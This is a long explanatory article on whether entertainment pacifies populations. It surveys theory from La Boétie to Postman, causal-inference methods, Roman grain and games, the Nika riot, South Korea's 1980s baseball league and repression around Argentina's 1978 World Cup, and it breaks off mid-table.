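# Entertainment and distraction as tools of political control, from Roman games to AI

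## The idea that entertainment keeps people quiet, and how to test it

Entertainment as a tool of political control is the practice, real or alleged, of keeping people from opposing their rulers by amusing them. The best-known version of the accusation is the Roman poet Juvenal's phrase "bread and circuses". Later critics have made the same charge against football, television and, most recently, video feeds that software assembles for each viewer and companion chatbots. All of these would count as soft control, which means keeping power by shaping what people enjoy, notice and want, with little open repression. The supposed result is pacification, a fall in people's readiness to oppose their government, achieved without force or threats.

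It is hard to establish whether entertainment pacifies people. A government may put on games and its people may stay quiet for unrelated reasons.

### The claim from La Boétie to Postman

The classic version of this claim comes from the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, in which the sixteenth-century French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie asked why so many people obey one man. He wrote that ancient rulers used plays, gladiators, strange animals and pictures as bait, and he called such pleasures "the instruments of tyranny". In his account, crowds cheered emperors for feasts and coins that the emperors had first taken from them, and Romans mourned Nero because they remembered his games.

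La Boétie's clearest example was Lydia, a kingdom in what is now western Turkey. The Persian king Cyrus had captured its capital, Sardis, and the inhabitants rebelled. In La Boétie's account, Cyrus didn't want to sack such a fine city or keep an army there, so he opened brothels, taverns and public games, told the people to enjoy them, and never had to use force against the Lydians again.

In the older version of the story, told in Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), the idea came from Croesus, the defeated Lydian king, who feared that Cyrus would sell his people into slavery. Croesus advised Cyrus to forbid the Lydians weapons, to dress them in tunics and knee-boots, and to have them teach their sons the lyre, singing, dancing and shopkeeping. Herodotus mentions no brothels, taverns or public games. Cyrus also ordered his general to enslave everyone else who had joined the attack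 on Sardis. If the Lydians did stay quiet afterwards, music is only one possible reason, and the loss of their weapons is a more obvious one.

La Boétie thought games and other amusements helped to subdue the common people, but he did not rest his whole case on them either. He named habit as the first reason people accept servitude. He thought the real secret of domination was a chain of people who profit from it: five or six favourites around the ruler, six hundred below them and six thousand below those.

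The English novelist Aldous Huxley applied the idea to modern mass media. In *Brave New World* (1932) a world government keeps order through pleasure, and in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958) Huxley explained that this government uses non-stop distractions as "instruments of policy" to keep people from paying too much attention to their social and political situation. But the novel's rulers also breed and condition their subjects, so entertainment is never their only means of control. Huxley thought that the dictators of his own day still relied mostly on repeating slogans, suppressing facts and stirring up useful passions, and he expected future dictators to add distraction to these methods. Commercial media companies in the Western democracies, not dictators, produced the distractions he saw around him.

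The American media critic Neil Postman (1985), in *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, developed this idea by contrasting two novelists. George Orwell, in *1984*, feared people who would ban books, while Huxley feared a world in which nobody wanted to read one. Postman thought Huxley might be the better guide to the United States. He did not object to all television entertainment. He thought television did most harm when it turned news, politics and religion into a show and was most useful when it showed junk, and he saw no conspiracy behind it. He also observed that tyrants have always known the value of amusements but have always relied on censorship too. This counts against the simple form of the claim, because a ruler who fully trusted amusement would have little need of censors.

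### Five ways to pacify, and one effect in the other direction

These writers describe several different processes, often in the same paragraph. A test has to separate them, because each would leave different traces.

In the **escape effect**, entertainment makes daily life more bearable, and the government benefits from the better mood. People know as much about the government's failures as before, but they mind them less. Satisfaction with life should therefore rise while political knowledge stays level. The source of the entertainment shouldn't matter, so a hostile foreign broadcaster would work as well as a state channel. This is one possible explanation for the finding that East Germans who could receive West German television were more content with their own regime.

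**Crowding out** means that entertainment takes time and attention that would otherwise have gone to news or politics. If this happens, time diaries would show fewer hours spent on news, and political quizzes would show fewer correct answers, whatever people's mood. The effect depends on what the entertainment replaces, since someone who gives up card games for television serials loses no political information.

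**Timed distraction** means changing the subject when a particular event could lead to protest. The evidence for it is when the content appears. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a research review, lists increases in "soft" content around sensitive periods among the signs researchers can look for. If comedy were equally plentiful all year, that would point to something else.

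In the **gratitude effect**, people credit the ruler for the pleasures the ruler provides or permits, as Nero's mourners did. This should raise approval of the ruler, most of all among people who believe the ruler is responsible for those pleasures. Pleasures that people enjoy in defiance of the ruler should not raise it.

**Loss of civic skill.** Long exposure to light entertainment leaves people less informed or less engaged in public life. This effect should appear years later, most clearly in people who watched as children, and outlast the programmes, whereas a good mood may end when the series does.

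**Gathering effect.** Entertainment can also do the opposite of pacifying people, by turning an audience or fan community into a group that can organise. La Boétie wrote that under a tyrant, the people who still love freedom are powerless, however many they are, because they do not know one another. Such people can meet at a stadium or on a fan forum. The effect can be tested by looking at collective action, in which people act together for a political aim, as in a protest or a strike. If the effect is real, members of supporters' clubs and fan groups should be overrepresented among the participants, and protesters should use those groups' chants and message channels.

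### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows where each mechanism does its work. Suppose that a government has done something that people resent. The share of the population that takes action is

share who act = share who notice × share of those who would act.

Suppose a protest needs 10% of the population to succeed, because the police can disperse anything smaller. If 40% of people notice the grievance and 30% of those would act, then 12% act and the protest succeeds. If entertainment cuts the share who notice to 25%, only 7.5% act and the protest fails, even though the people who notice are no less angry than before.

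| Mechanism | What changes | Example | Share who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entertainment | Nothing | 40% × 30% | 12% |
| Crowding out | Noticing, for as long as the habit lasts | 25% × 30% | 7.5% |
| Timed distraction | Noticing, for a few days | 25% × 30%, then 40% × 30% | 7.5%, then 12% |
| Escape effect | Willingness to act, through mood | 40% × 20% | 8% |
| Gratitude effect | Willingness to act, through approval of the ruler | 40% × 24% | 9.6% |
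| Loss of civic skill | Both, over years | 35% × 28% | 9.8% |
| Crowding out together with the gathering effect | Noticing falls, willingness rises | 25% × 45% | 11.25% |

In the row for loss of civic skill, neither change alone would stop the protest. If noticing fell to 35% and willingness stayed at 30%, 10.5% would act. If noticing stayed at 40% and willingness fell to 28%, 11.2% would. Together, the two changes lower the figure to 9.8%, which is below the threshold. The last row shows why the same entertainment can both pacify people and bring them together. Fewer people notice the grievance, but those who do are in touch with one another and more willing to act, so the protest still happens.

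The threshold also makes the size of an effect a poor guide to its political importance. If 30% of people would otherwise act, the same proportional cut in noticing still leaves almost 19%, enough for the protest to go ahead. If only 6% would act even without entertainment, there is no protest for it to prevent, however many people watch it.

The multiplication assumes that the people who stop noticing are typical of those who noticed before, which may not be true. In the example, 40 of every 100 people notice; 12 of them act and 28 do nothing. If the 15 people whom entertainment distracts all come from those 28, noticing falls to 25%, but 12% still act. Entertainment would then have distracted only people who posed no danger to the government.

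### Informational autocracy

The claim that entertainment keeps people quiet can be compared with a more exact theory from political economy, which explains how a ruler might keep power without much violence. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2018) argues that many recent autocrats survive by convincing citizens that they are competent. In the paper's model, the ruler is either competent or incompetent, and a small "informed elite" can see which, but the general public cannot. The public judges from its living standards and the messages it receives, and it revolts if it concludes that the ruler is incompetent.

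An incompetent ruler can censor the elite's messages, buy the elite's silence (co-optation), broadcast propaganda, or repress protest. All of these cost money that would otherwise raise living standards, and poor living standards are themselves a sign of incompetence. In a shorter account of the model, Guriev and Treisman explain that censorship and co-optation are substitutes, since both stop embarrassing messages, while propaganda complements the other tools. Citizens can have good reason to believe some propaganda, because a competent ruler can simply show evidence of competence, while an incompetent one has to pay to fake it. The ruler uses repression only when no combination of non-violent tools would keep him in power, so violence can be a sign of weakness.

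Whether such a system is possible depends on the size of the informed elite and how much attention the public pays to political messages. In poor countries, repression is cheaper. In highly modern ones, the elite is usually too large to silence. Countries between these extremes may become either democracies or informational autocracies, depending on how well political messages reach ordinary people.

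The record of violence fits the theory. Guriev and Treisman found that 58% of dictators who took office in the 1980s and lasted at least five years had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. They mention other likely causes of the decline, including the human rights movement and the end of the Cold War. Talgatova cites work from 2025 by Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin, who argue that propaganda complements repression rather than replacing it, and that the two often rise and fall together.

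Entertainment is not among the tools in the 2018 article. Guriev and Treisman's later book, *Spin Dictators*, does touch on light entertainment through a Peruvian talk show whose host praised President Alberto Fujimori. A review of the book in Mere Orthodoxy likens its rulers to those of *Brave New World* but acknowledges that the match is inexact. The difference matters a great deal here. In Guriev and Treisman's model, citizens are deceived about something they care about, the ruler's competence. Huxley's citizens are amused, and a comedy can amuse people without containing any claim about the ruler's competence, true or false.

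Entertainment could still enter the model in two places. Citizens might count an enjoyable evening as part of their standard of living and think better of the ruler for it, which would be a form of the gratitude effect. Or entertainment might make people pay less attention to politics. A distracted public would miss the ruler's propaganda as well as the elite's warnings, and the theory requires political messages to get through. Crowding out is therefore a different way of ruling from informational autocracy, and a government that pursues both may find that one interferes with the other. Talgatova's classification separates them, defining propaganda as the production of political content and "feel-good" distraction as the production of non-political content.

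### Why proof is difficult

Much of the historical evidence concerns what rulers wanted, but showing that entertainment had the effect they intended takes separate evidence. A minister's order for more comedies shows that the minister hoped they would have some effect, but not whether they changed anyone in the audience. Entertainment can also have effects that nobody planned. Postman described one produced by broadcasters who only wanted to make good television.

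Comparing viewers with non-viewers cannot by itself show that entertainment keeps people quiet, because people choose what they watch. Those with little interest in politics may prefer light programmes, and they would be quieter than their neighbours even without television. Statisticians call this self-selection. Causation can also run the other way, when people who have given up on politics turn to entertainment for comfort.

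A population may be quiet because it is afraid or because it is content, and the absence of protest doesn't show which. Surveys are of limited help because people in unfree countries have reason to be careful with their answers. Guriev and Treisman found that highly educated people in non-democracies were more satisfied with their lives than the general public but approved less of their leaders. People can enjoy life and still want the government gone, so a rise in happiness is not by itself evidence of pacification. A better design compares people who live under the same police and laws but differ in their access to entertainment.

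### Natural experiments and instrumental variables

In a natural experiment, chance or geography, rather than choice, decides who is exposed to something. Suppose a range of hills blocks a television signal, so that some towns receive a channel and otherwise similar towns do not. Nobody chose a town for its reception, and the same government rules all the towns. If political attitudes differ between the two groups of towns, the difference is hard to attribute to people's tastes or to fear of the government.

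The comparison is still imperfect, since some people in the towns with a signal never watch and some in the others find a way to. An instrumental variable deals with this. It is something that changes people's exposure, is unrelated to their prior views, and can affect the outcome only through that exposure. In this example the signal is the instrument. Say that 70% of people watch the channel where there is a signal and 20% where there is none, and that 9% would join a protest in the first group of towns and 12% in the second. The estimated effect of watching is

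(9% − 12%) ÷ (70% − 20%) = −3 ÷ 50 = −0.06,

or a fall of six percentage points in readiness to protest. The raw gap between the towns is only three points, because the signal changed the viewing of only half the people. The estimate applies to that half. It says nothing about enthusiasts who would have found a way to watch regardless.

Such a study fails if the hills also made the towns poorer, or if the signal brought in something besides entertainment. The second problem is common because most channels carry both news and comedy. The hills block both, so the study measures the effect of the whole channel. To isolate the effect of entertainment, a researcher needs further evidence, such as what people watched or whether they learned anything from the news.

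Researchers can also do the random assignment themselves. *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested whether Chinese students lacked uncensored news because the state blocked it or because they did not want it. The experiment included 1,800 university students in Beijing. Chen and Yang randomly chose some to receive free tools for getting around censorship for 18 months, while the rest kept the ordinary censored internet. Some of those with the tools were also encouraged, for four months, to visit blocked Western news sites. Nearly half of the students who had only the tools never used them, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked news. Encouragement led students to read blocked news, and they kept reading it after the encouragement ended. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves.

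Because a lottery decided which students received the encouragement, the encouragement can be used as an instrument to estimate the effects of reading foreign news, as long as it affected the students' views only through that reading. The students who read more became more sceptical of the government and less satisfied with its performance, but no more likely to plan a protest.

The first result resembles Huxley's world, in which a ban is hardly needed. Entertainment crowding out news would produce this lack of interest, but it can also arise without entertainment. Chen and Yang attribute the low demand largely to students underestimating what uncensored news was worth to them, and they did not vary the supply of entertainment. The protest result matters for the arithmetic above because it separates the two terms, since more of these students noticed but the share prepared to protest in the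 streets did not change.

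## Games and grain in ancient Rome

The slogan "bread and circuses", used to accuse rulers of distracting the public with entertainment, comes from ancient Rome. Rome also has one of the longest records of rulers paying for public amusement. Most of that record concerns what emperors gave and what upper-class writers thought of it, and very little comes from the spectators.

### Juvenal's joke and Fronto's advice

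Juvenal coined "bread and circuses" in *Satire 10* (1918 translation), an early second-century AD poem about people who ruin themselves by getting what they pray for. His example of a foolish wish for power is Sejanus, the guard commander who ran Rome for the emperor Tiberius until being executed in AD 31. In the poem, metalworkers melt down the statues of Sejanus to make frying pans and slop-pails. Bystanders say they never liked him, ask what the charge was, and lose interest when they hear that a long letter has come from the emperor. Juvenal adds that the same people would have hailed Sejanus as emperor if his plot had worked. He says the people once handed out army commands and consulships but now long only for bread and games.

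The passage criticizes the Roman public, and no emperor in it uses games to achieve anything. The historian Devereaux (2024), in *Collections*, points out that these Romans first lose their votes, then stop caring about public affairs, and only then want bread and circuses, which is not the order the slogan now suggests. The crowd in the poem is also afraid, which gives it reasons to keep quiet that have nothing to do with chariot racing. The bystanders hear that many more people are going to die, so they hurry to trample the corpse where their slaves can see them and nobody can accuse them of disloyalty.

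Satire is poor evidence of policy. Juvenal wrote about eighty years after Sejanus fell, in the voice of a scold who exaggerates for effect. The poem later mocks Cicero for the eloquence that got him killed, even though Cicero had used it to defend the Republic, so it is hardly a call for the people to take back their power.

Marcus Cornelius Fronto, an orator who taught the future emperor Marcus Aurelius, is a better witness to official thinking. In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Emperor and the Plebs* reproduces, Fronto praised an emperor for paying attention even to actors and circus performers. He wrote that grain and shows hold the Roman people, and that neglecting amusements makes a ruler more unpopular than neglecting serious business, though it does less damage. He thought people wanted shows more than gifts of money, because money satisfies only those on the grain list,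 one at a time, while a show pleases the whole population. Fronto was describing the gratitude effect, and he approved of it. But he was writing in praise of an emperor, and he knew more about what the court believed than about what the audience thought.

### Who received the grain

Roman officials had tried to steady grain prices for centuries before the handouts began. In 123 BC the politician Gaius Gracchus set up a monthly grain ration at a low fixed price, and in 58 BC another politician, Clodius, made it free. The treasury paid, largely out of revenue from the provinces. According to Devereaux, the number of recipients peaked at over 300,000 citizens in the 50s BC. Julius Caesar cut it to 150,000, and Augustus, the first emperor, set it at about 200,000, in a city of nearly a million people. Recipients probably had to be legally independent, which in practice meant about one per household.

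The ration was five *modii* a month, or about 44 litres of unmilled grain. A household needed between 100 and 200 *modii* a year, so the dole's 60 covered 30% to 60% of a family's basic needs, and the family had to earn the rest. Devereaux estimates the annual cost at around 60 million sesterces, compared with well over 400 million for the army under Augustus. About four-fifths of the city's grain still came through the market, but the state's share discouraged hoarding and speculation, which could turn a poor harvest into a shortage and a riot.

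Grain therefore kept the city calm by removing a grievance, whereas games, in theory, keep people from acting on a grievance they still have. The history also doesn't fit the idea that Romans gave up their republic for food, since Caesar, who did more than anyone to end it, halved the number of people receiving grain. Devereaux thinks the Romans gave up their votes for peace, which would mean that the passivity Juvenal mocked began as exhaustion. Civil wars had come and gone from 91 to 31 BC, and he roughly estimates that Italy supplied 170,000 soldiers a year throughout.

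### From competing politicians to a single giver

Under the Republic, magistrates staged the festival games, and politicians used them to compete for popularity. Augustus began to displace these rivals. *Emperors and the Games* cites his claim to have given games four times in his own name and twenty-three times for magistrates who were away or short of money. By the fourth century the state had taken over the games entirely. Main (2013) notes in *Mob Politics* that even when a private citizen paid for an event, only the emperor could receive the people's thanks. Such a rule makes sense only if emperors valued that gratitude and wanted it for themselves.

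The games took up less of people's time than the slogan implies. The regular calendar under Augustus had 77 days of public games, 56 of them in the theatre and 17 in the Circus Maximus, the great racetrack. The Circus held perhaps 150,000 people and Rome's three theatres at most 28,000 between them. With every seat full, and a population of one million, that comes to

(17 × 150,000 + 56 × 28,000) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 4.1

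days a year for the average inhabitant. Gladiator fights and one-off celebrations came on top, and by the mid-fourth century the calendar had grown to 177 days. People can also talk about racing all week. Still, crowding out is hard to credit in Augustus's Rome if it depends on hours spent watching.

### Depoliticisation, custom or petition

Many writers have seen the games as a way to draw the people away from politics. In an introduction to Suetonius's *Life of Domitian*, the editor Davis wrote that the average emperor "quailed before the hoots and ill will" of the mob, and that Domitian put on games and arena massacres to win over the idle masses. The fourth-century historian Ammianus Marcellinus complained that the Circus was the common people's temple, home and assembly.

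In *Bread and Circuses* (first published in French in 1976), the French historian Paul Veyne rejected the view that emperors provided games and grain to keep the people out of politics. He started from euergetism, the custom by which rich people in Greek and Roman cities paid for buildings, feasts and shows for their fellow citizens. Marci, in *Doni politici e prestazioni evergetiche*, a commentary on Veyne, describes such giving as both a duty and a privilege of the wealthy, whether their motive was civic pride, altruism or ambition. For Veyne, an emperor's generosity displayed his majesty and his regard for his people.

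Veyne's argument undermines the common inference that games must have been meant to pacify people, since rich men gave them in cities where they had no throne to protect. It has less force against the claim that games did pacify people, because a customary gift can still make people grateful. Custom alone also doesn't explain why emperors kept all the thanks for themselves.

Other historians stress what crowds did in the emperor's presence. Several passages in MIT OpenCourseWare describe protests. The historian Tacitus says that under Tiberius, high grain prices almost led to a riot, and that for several days people in the theatre made demands of the emperor more freely than usual. Tiberius scolded the magistrates and the senate for failing to control them, and said in his own defence that he imported far more grain than Augustus had. During a shortage under Claudius, a mob in the Forum pelted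 the emperor with abuse and pieces of bread until he escaped through a back door. He then insured merchants against storm losses and offered large bounties for building ships.

Romans also protested about matters other than food. Under Nero, a crowd besieged the senate house to stop a mass execution. Most of the victims were plainly innocent, and they included women and children. On another occasion, crowds pulled down images of Nero's new wife, Poppaea, and carried statues of his former wife, Octavia, through the streets. Nero used soldiers against both protests. So even with free grain and frequent shows, the emperor still needed troops to control the people, and they still cared about justice and whom he married, contrary to Juvenal's claim that they wanted only bread and games.

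For Romans who had lost their assemblies, the shows were one of the few occasions on which thousands of them could address the ruler together. Although protest inside a theatre can be read as a safety valve that let people shout and go home satisfied, public protest also made Tiberius feel obliged to answer for his grain policy and led Claudius to change his.

### The circus factions

By the sixth century the centre of the empire had moved to Constantinople, where the racetrack, the Hippodrome, stood next to the palace. The circus factions, the organisations behind the Blue, Green, Red and White teams, ran the races there. Main traces their rise to a reorganisation, probably in the fifth century, that made them responsible for performers, horses and equipment across the empire, mostly at public expense. Ambitious men who would once have paid for games now sought the factions' support.

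Emperors took sides between the chariot-racing factions. Antigone's *Chariot-Racing Hooliganism?* (2021) recounts that Theodosius II favoured the Greens and changed the seating to suit them, while his successor, Marcian, barred Greens from public office. Anastasius tried to stay neutral but eventually supported the less popular Reds. Justinian, who came to the throne in 527, backed the Blues.

Scholars have long disputed whether the factions were political. The classicist Alan Cameron argued in *Circus Factions* (1976) that they were not, and likened their violence to football hooliganism. Main accepts that Cameron showed neither colour stood for a religious party, a district or a social class, but argues that he undervalued the factions' role in airing grievances and legitimising emperors. Feeney (2026), in *Abusing Your Rulers*, objects that Cameron's definition of politics is too narrow.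 He argues that people who gather to denounce an official or demand the release of prisoners are acting politically, whether or not they have an ideology.

Feeney's main evidence is the transcript of an argument between the Greens and Justinian's herald, which survives in a ninth-century chronicle. The Greens wish the emperor victory and then complain about a palace official named Kalopodios. The herald insults them and threatens to cut off their heads. The Greens list unpunished murders of their members, trade abuse with the Blues, and leave. Nobody can date the exchange securely, but Feeney considers it fairly typical. In 555 the Blues interrupted the city's anniversary games to protest about a bread shortage, embarrassing Justinian in front of Persian ambassadors.

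The transcript also gives some idea of how the factions organised. A man called Antlas directed the Greens' chants, like a chant leader among football supporters today. The enrolled Greens, perhaps 1,500 at most, sat together opposite the emperor's box.

If Cameron is right that men joined the Blues or Greens for the racing and not for politics, the factions are better evidence for the gathering effect. Entertainment would then have brought together people who had no common cause and given them the means to act on one later. Riots by groups that had formed for political reasons would not show this effect.

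### The Nika riot

In January 532, the city prefect of Constantinople was executing members of both racing factions, the Blues and the Greens, for killings in an earlier riot. The scaffold broke, and two of the condemned, one from each faction, survived. Monks took them to a church, where the prefect posted guards. At the races on 13 January, both factions called on the emperor Justinian to pardon the men, but he ignored them. By the twenty-second race, the Blues and Greens were chanting "Nika" ("conquer") together.

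Procopius, in *Justinian Suppresses the Nika Revolt, 532*, relates that the factions made a truce, seized prisoners on their way to execution and opened the jail. Fire destroyed much of the city, including the great church of Hagia Sophia. On the second day Justinian seems to have tried to calm the rioters by offering more races, but they ignored him. They demanded the dismissal of John the Cappadocian, the prefect whom many hated for his taxes, and of Tribonian, the chief legal official, who was reputed to be corrupt. Justinian dismissed both, but the riot went on. When he came to the Hippodrome with a Bible, apologised and promised an amnesty, many in the crowd refused it. The crowd then proclaimed Hypatius emperor. He was a nephew of Anastasius and, by Procopius's account, did not want the job.

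Justinian put the revolt down by splitting the alliance and then massacring those who remained. His official Narses carried gold into the Hippodrome and reminded the leading Blues that the emperor had always favoured them, and their followers began to leave. The generals Belisarius and Mundus then attacked the crowd from two sides. Procopius, who was Belisarius's legal adviser, puts the dead at more than thirty thousand. Nobody can check the figure, but the massacre was undoubtedly large. The next day soldiers killed Hypatius and his brother.

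Bury (1923), in *History of the Later Roman Empire*, attributes the rising to widespread discontent with the administration, and thinks the authorities would ordinarily have suppressed the original faction riot easily. Senators who disliked Justinian may also have steered the crowd towards replacing him. The factions organised anger that already existed, since they had given tens of thousands of discontented people leaders, chants and a place to meet. Once the two colours stopped fighting each other, the police could no longer deal with them separately.

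In ordinary years, the rivalry between the Blues and the Greens probably helped emperors, because partisans who were busy opposing each other had less energy to oppose the palace. Procopius called the rivalry a disease of the soul that could set even brothers against each other. But Justinian had recently begun to treat the factions more evenly, which upset the Blues and left the Greens still aggrieved. The Blues retained some gratitude, and Narses could still appeal to them by recalling Justinian's past favours, but he needed gold as well.

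### The limits of the Roman evidence

Evidence that the games pacified Romans is much harder to find in this record than evidence that they inspired gratitude or drew people together. No large city had Rome's grain, garrison and laws but lacked games, so there is no natural experiment to isolate the games' effect. The loss of elections, the end of the civil wars and the growth of imperial shows also overlapped, so historians cannot separate their effects.

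The surviving sources are also lopsided, because chroniclers recorded riots but had nothing to record when a revolt never began. Their accounts could look much the same whether the games had prevented many revolts or none.

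## Sport under military rule in South Korea and Argentina

Twentieth-century governments left far better records than Rome's emperors. Historians can follow month by month how South Korea's military government set up a professional baseball league. Argentina's truth commission recorded when and where the security forces seized people around the 1978 football World Cup. The best measurements of sport's effect on the public come from Africa, where researchers have compared protest and opinion after football wins, draws and losses.

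### The "3S" policy

Chun Doo-hwan, a South Korean general, took power through a coup that began in December 1979. On 17 May 1980 his forces declared martial law nationwide and banned all political activity. Soldiers then crushed a pro-democracy uprising in the southern city of Gwangju, killing well over a hundred people. Chun became president that August, in an election that the National Election Commission's *The 11th Presidential Election* calls a mere formality.

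Koreans use the label "3S", for sports, screen and sex, to describe a policy they believe Chun adopted next. In the usual account, he wanted people to go to stadiums and cinemas instead of gathering in the squares. Several measures from the following years seem to fit this account. In January 1982 the government ended the midnight-to-4 a.m. curfew that had been in force in much of the country since 1945. A month later the erotic film *Madam Aema* opened in Seoul, where more than 310,000 people saw it in four months. The previous dictator, Park Chung-hee, had banned such films. In March 1982 Chun threw the ceremonial first pitch of a new professional baseball league, and professional football and traditional wrestling followed in 1983.

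These measures would have worked in different ways. A baseball season can crowd out political news, while the end of a curfew might make people grateful to the ruler. Ending the curfew was also risky for the government because it let people hold meetings late at night.

Whether anyone planned the measures as a package is much less certain. In the Korea Times article *Three S's in 1980s*, Kang treats the 3S policy as a conspiracy theory. Cho Joon-hyoung, a researcher at the Korean Film Archive, told Kang that he knew of no official document adopting such a policy, although he found the interpretation convincing.

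One account of the policy's origin is also weak. In 2005 the Korean broadcaster MBC reported that Ryuzo Sejima, a Japanese officer turned businessman, met Chun in August 1980 and advised him to calm the public by hosting the Olympics. Park Cheol-eon, a former minister who had served on the military government's interim committee, told Kang that he had never heard of the 3S policy. He said similar changes abroad had forced Chun to relax controls. He had reason to defend his old colleagues, but the account is also doubtful because Park Chung-hee's government had already approved an Olympic bid in September 1979. Sejima could at most have encouraged Chun to revive it.

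Kang traces the label to the American occupation of Japan after 1945, when "sex" referred mainly to the status of women. In Kang's account, Koreans borrowed the phrase and misread it. But the label's origin has little bearing on what Chun's government did, and there is direct evidence of what it did with baseball.

### How the government set up the baseball league

The fullest account is in Kim Eun-sik's *1970년대 한국사회의 변동과 프로야구의 탄생* (2019), a study of Korean society in the 1970s and the birth of professional baseball. In May 1981 the presidential office, the Blue House, summoned Park Young-gil, manager of the Lotte company's baseball team. On his way in, Park met the head of the football association coming out. Chun's secretary for education and culture asked Park what he thought of making baseball professional, and Park guessed that the football official had just been asked the same question.

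Park alerted two baseball officials, Lee Yong-il and Lee Ho-heon, who wrote an 18-page plan. The government turned it into a "basic plan" in August, and Chun approved it in November. With Chun's backing, the two men persuaded the heads of large companies to found six teams. The league was founded on 11 December and played its first game on 27 March 1982, less than a year after the first summons. Baseball went first because it was cheaper than football, whose association had asked for heavy subsidies, while the baseball officials said some tax relief would be enough.

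The government's hold on the league was obvious at the opening game. The score was 7–7 after nine innings and it was getting dark, but floodlights had been close to taboo since the oil crises of the 1970s. League officials hesitated for about ten minutes and switched them on only after consulting someone in the government.

The timetable proves that the government created the league, but not why. In *한국프로야구의 창립배경과 성립과정*, which draws on official papers and interviews, Kim Myoung-gwoun concluded that founding the league was a political choice meant to preserve the regime and promote national harmony. Kim Eun-sik likewise considers it clear that a government that had come to power by coup and massacre needed to turn public attention away from politics. The political motive for baseball is therefore well supported. For the films and the curfew, the evidence of such a motive is mostly their timing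 and how well they fit the story.

### Baseball before Chun

Kim Eun-sik argues that the 3S account is only half the explanation, because baseball was growing quickly before Chun came to power. The number of television sets in South Korea rose from about 378,000 in 1970 to 4.9 million in 1980. High-school baseball, once played mostly in Seoul, Incheon, Busan and Daegu, spread to the rest of the country. The turning point came in 1972, when Gunsan Commercial High School, from the southwest, came back from 4–1 down in the last inning to win a national final 5–4. Hundreds of thousands of people cheered the players as they toured the region in open-topped military vehicles.

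After that, hometown associations filled Seoul's Dongdaemun stadium whenever their schools played. Lee Yong-il recalled that these crowds first convinced him a professional league could work, and he made regional teams the basis of the 1981 plan.

In 1975 Hong Yun-hee, a businessman who had worked in the United States, made an earlier attempt to start a professional baseball league. He deposited $200,000 of his own money and won over most of the people who ran company teams. But the amateur baseball association feared losing its best players for international tournaments, which excluded professionals, and the education ministry took its side. The plan collapsed in March 1976, and the ministry said only that it was premature. Kim Eun-sik suspects that night games were another obstacle, because the government was telling everyone to save energy.

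Park Chung-hee's government generally preached austerity. It taxed luxuries heavily and banned public performance of 175 popular songs in July 1975 and another 223 that December. It also jailed 4,361 political prisoners between 1972 and 1979. Chun loosened controls on entertainment but not on opposition. In one assessment, the CIA judged his regime more repressive than Park's and predicted that he would ease restrictions somewhat as his support grew and the economy improved. Chun may therefore have relaxed rules on films and nightlife out of growing confidence as well as to distract the public.

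Kim Eun-sik's strongest evidence that baseball did not depend on Chun is that the league kept growing after he lost power. This does not rule out a political motive, because a ruler looking for a distraction would sensibly choose something people already liked. But baseball's existing popularity makes any effect harder to measure, because without Chun many of the same people would have spent their evenings watching high-school or company baseball.

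Accounts of how Koreans felt about the league differ. Im's study of 1980s sports films, *1980년대 스포츠영화의 시대적 표상 연구*, describes baseball as both a project of Chun's government and a psychological refuge for people after Gwangju, which would be an escape effect. One former player from Gwangju told Kim Eun-sik that people he knew had been among the victims there, but that as an athlete he had benefited from Chun and respected him for that. This is the gratitude effect, though it comes from a man whose career depended on the league rather than from a spectator.

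### June 1987

If the aim was to prevent mass protest, the policy eventually failed. In June 1987, after five years of professional baseball and looser film censorship, hundreds of thousands of South Koreans demonstrated in cities across the country. They were protesting the death of a student under police torture and Chun's refusal to let voters choose the next president directly. On 29 June, Roh Tae-woo, Chun's chosen successor, conceded direct elections.

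The protests show that entertainment cannot be relied on to keep a population quiet indefinitely, but they don't rule out that the policy had some effect, because nobody knows how large they would have been without it. Entertainment may have kept many people at home and still left enough protesters to make the government give way.

The policy could also have delayed the protests, or distracted people who were never going to lead them. Students were at the centre of the movement, and a middle-aged baseball fan who stayed at home in 1983 may have joined only in 1987, when the cause had become much more popular. The years before 1987 are also weak evidence that the policy succeeded, because Chun had police and prisons as well as baseball, and living standards were rising fast.

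Comparing cities would not solve the problem, because the six original teams were based in large cities, which also had the most students, and television carried games to the rest of the country.

The Olympics may even have helped the protesters. Seoul was due to host the Games in September 1988, and sending soldiers against crowds in 1987, with the world's press watching, would have put the Games at risk. Argentina's military government had faced a similar problem before the 1978 World Cup and acted against its opponents before the press arrived.

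### The 1978 World Cup in Argentina

FIFA, football's governing body, had awarded Argentina the 1978 World Cup twelve years in advance, as Wahlig notes in *Double pass with the dictator*, so the generals who seized power in March 1976 inherited it. They then spent heavily on it. Tribune's *Argentina's Blood-Stained 1978 World Cup* (2022) puts the cost at more than $520 million and describes bulldozers driving hundreds of thousands of people out of shantytowns to make way for roads, stadiums and hotels.

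The government was also kidnapping and killing its opponents, and human rights groups were calling for a boycott. Edwards, Gläßel and Scharpf, in *The Repression behind International Sporting Events*, call the government's position a "scrutiny-publicity dilemma". A successful tournament would improve its reputation abroad but also bring in foreign reporters, who might meet its victims or see soldiers attack a demonstration. The government hired the American public relations firm Burson-Marsteller and entertained visiting journalists with barbecues, polo matches and trips to vineyards.

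In *International Sports Events and Repression in Autocracies*, Scharpf, Gläßel and Edwards (2022) tracked repression using the report of the truth commission that investigated the dictatorship after it fell. The report lists killings and disappearances with their times and places. In a disappearance, security forces secretly abducted someone and denied holding them; many of the victims never returned. The researchers counted these events in 497 departments, Argentina's local districts, on each day from 1 March to 25 June 1978, the date of the final, which gave them 58,107 observations.

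Five of the departments contained the host cities of Buenos Aires, Córdoba, Rosario, Mendoza and Mar del Plata. The researchers compared repression over time in these departments with repression elsewhere, controlling for population, literacy, past voting, rebel activity and earlier repression. Repression in the host cities rose in the months before the tournament and dropped sharply once play began, while elsewhere it stayed low throughout.

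The kind of violence changed too. The study's monthly estimates correspond to these totals:

| Recorded events | March | April | May | 1–25 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearances | 62 | 56 | 111 | 40 |
| Killings | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Both, per day | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

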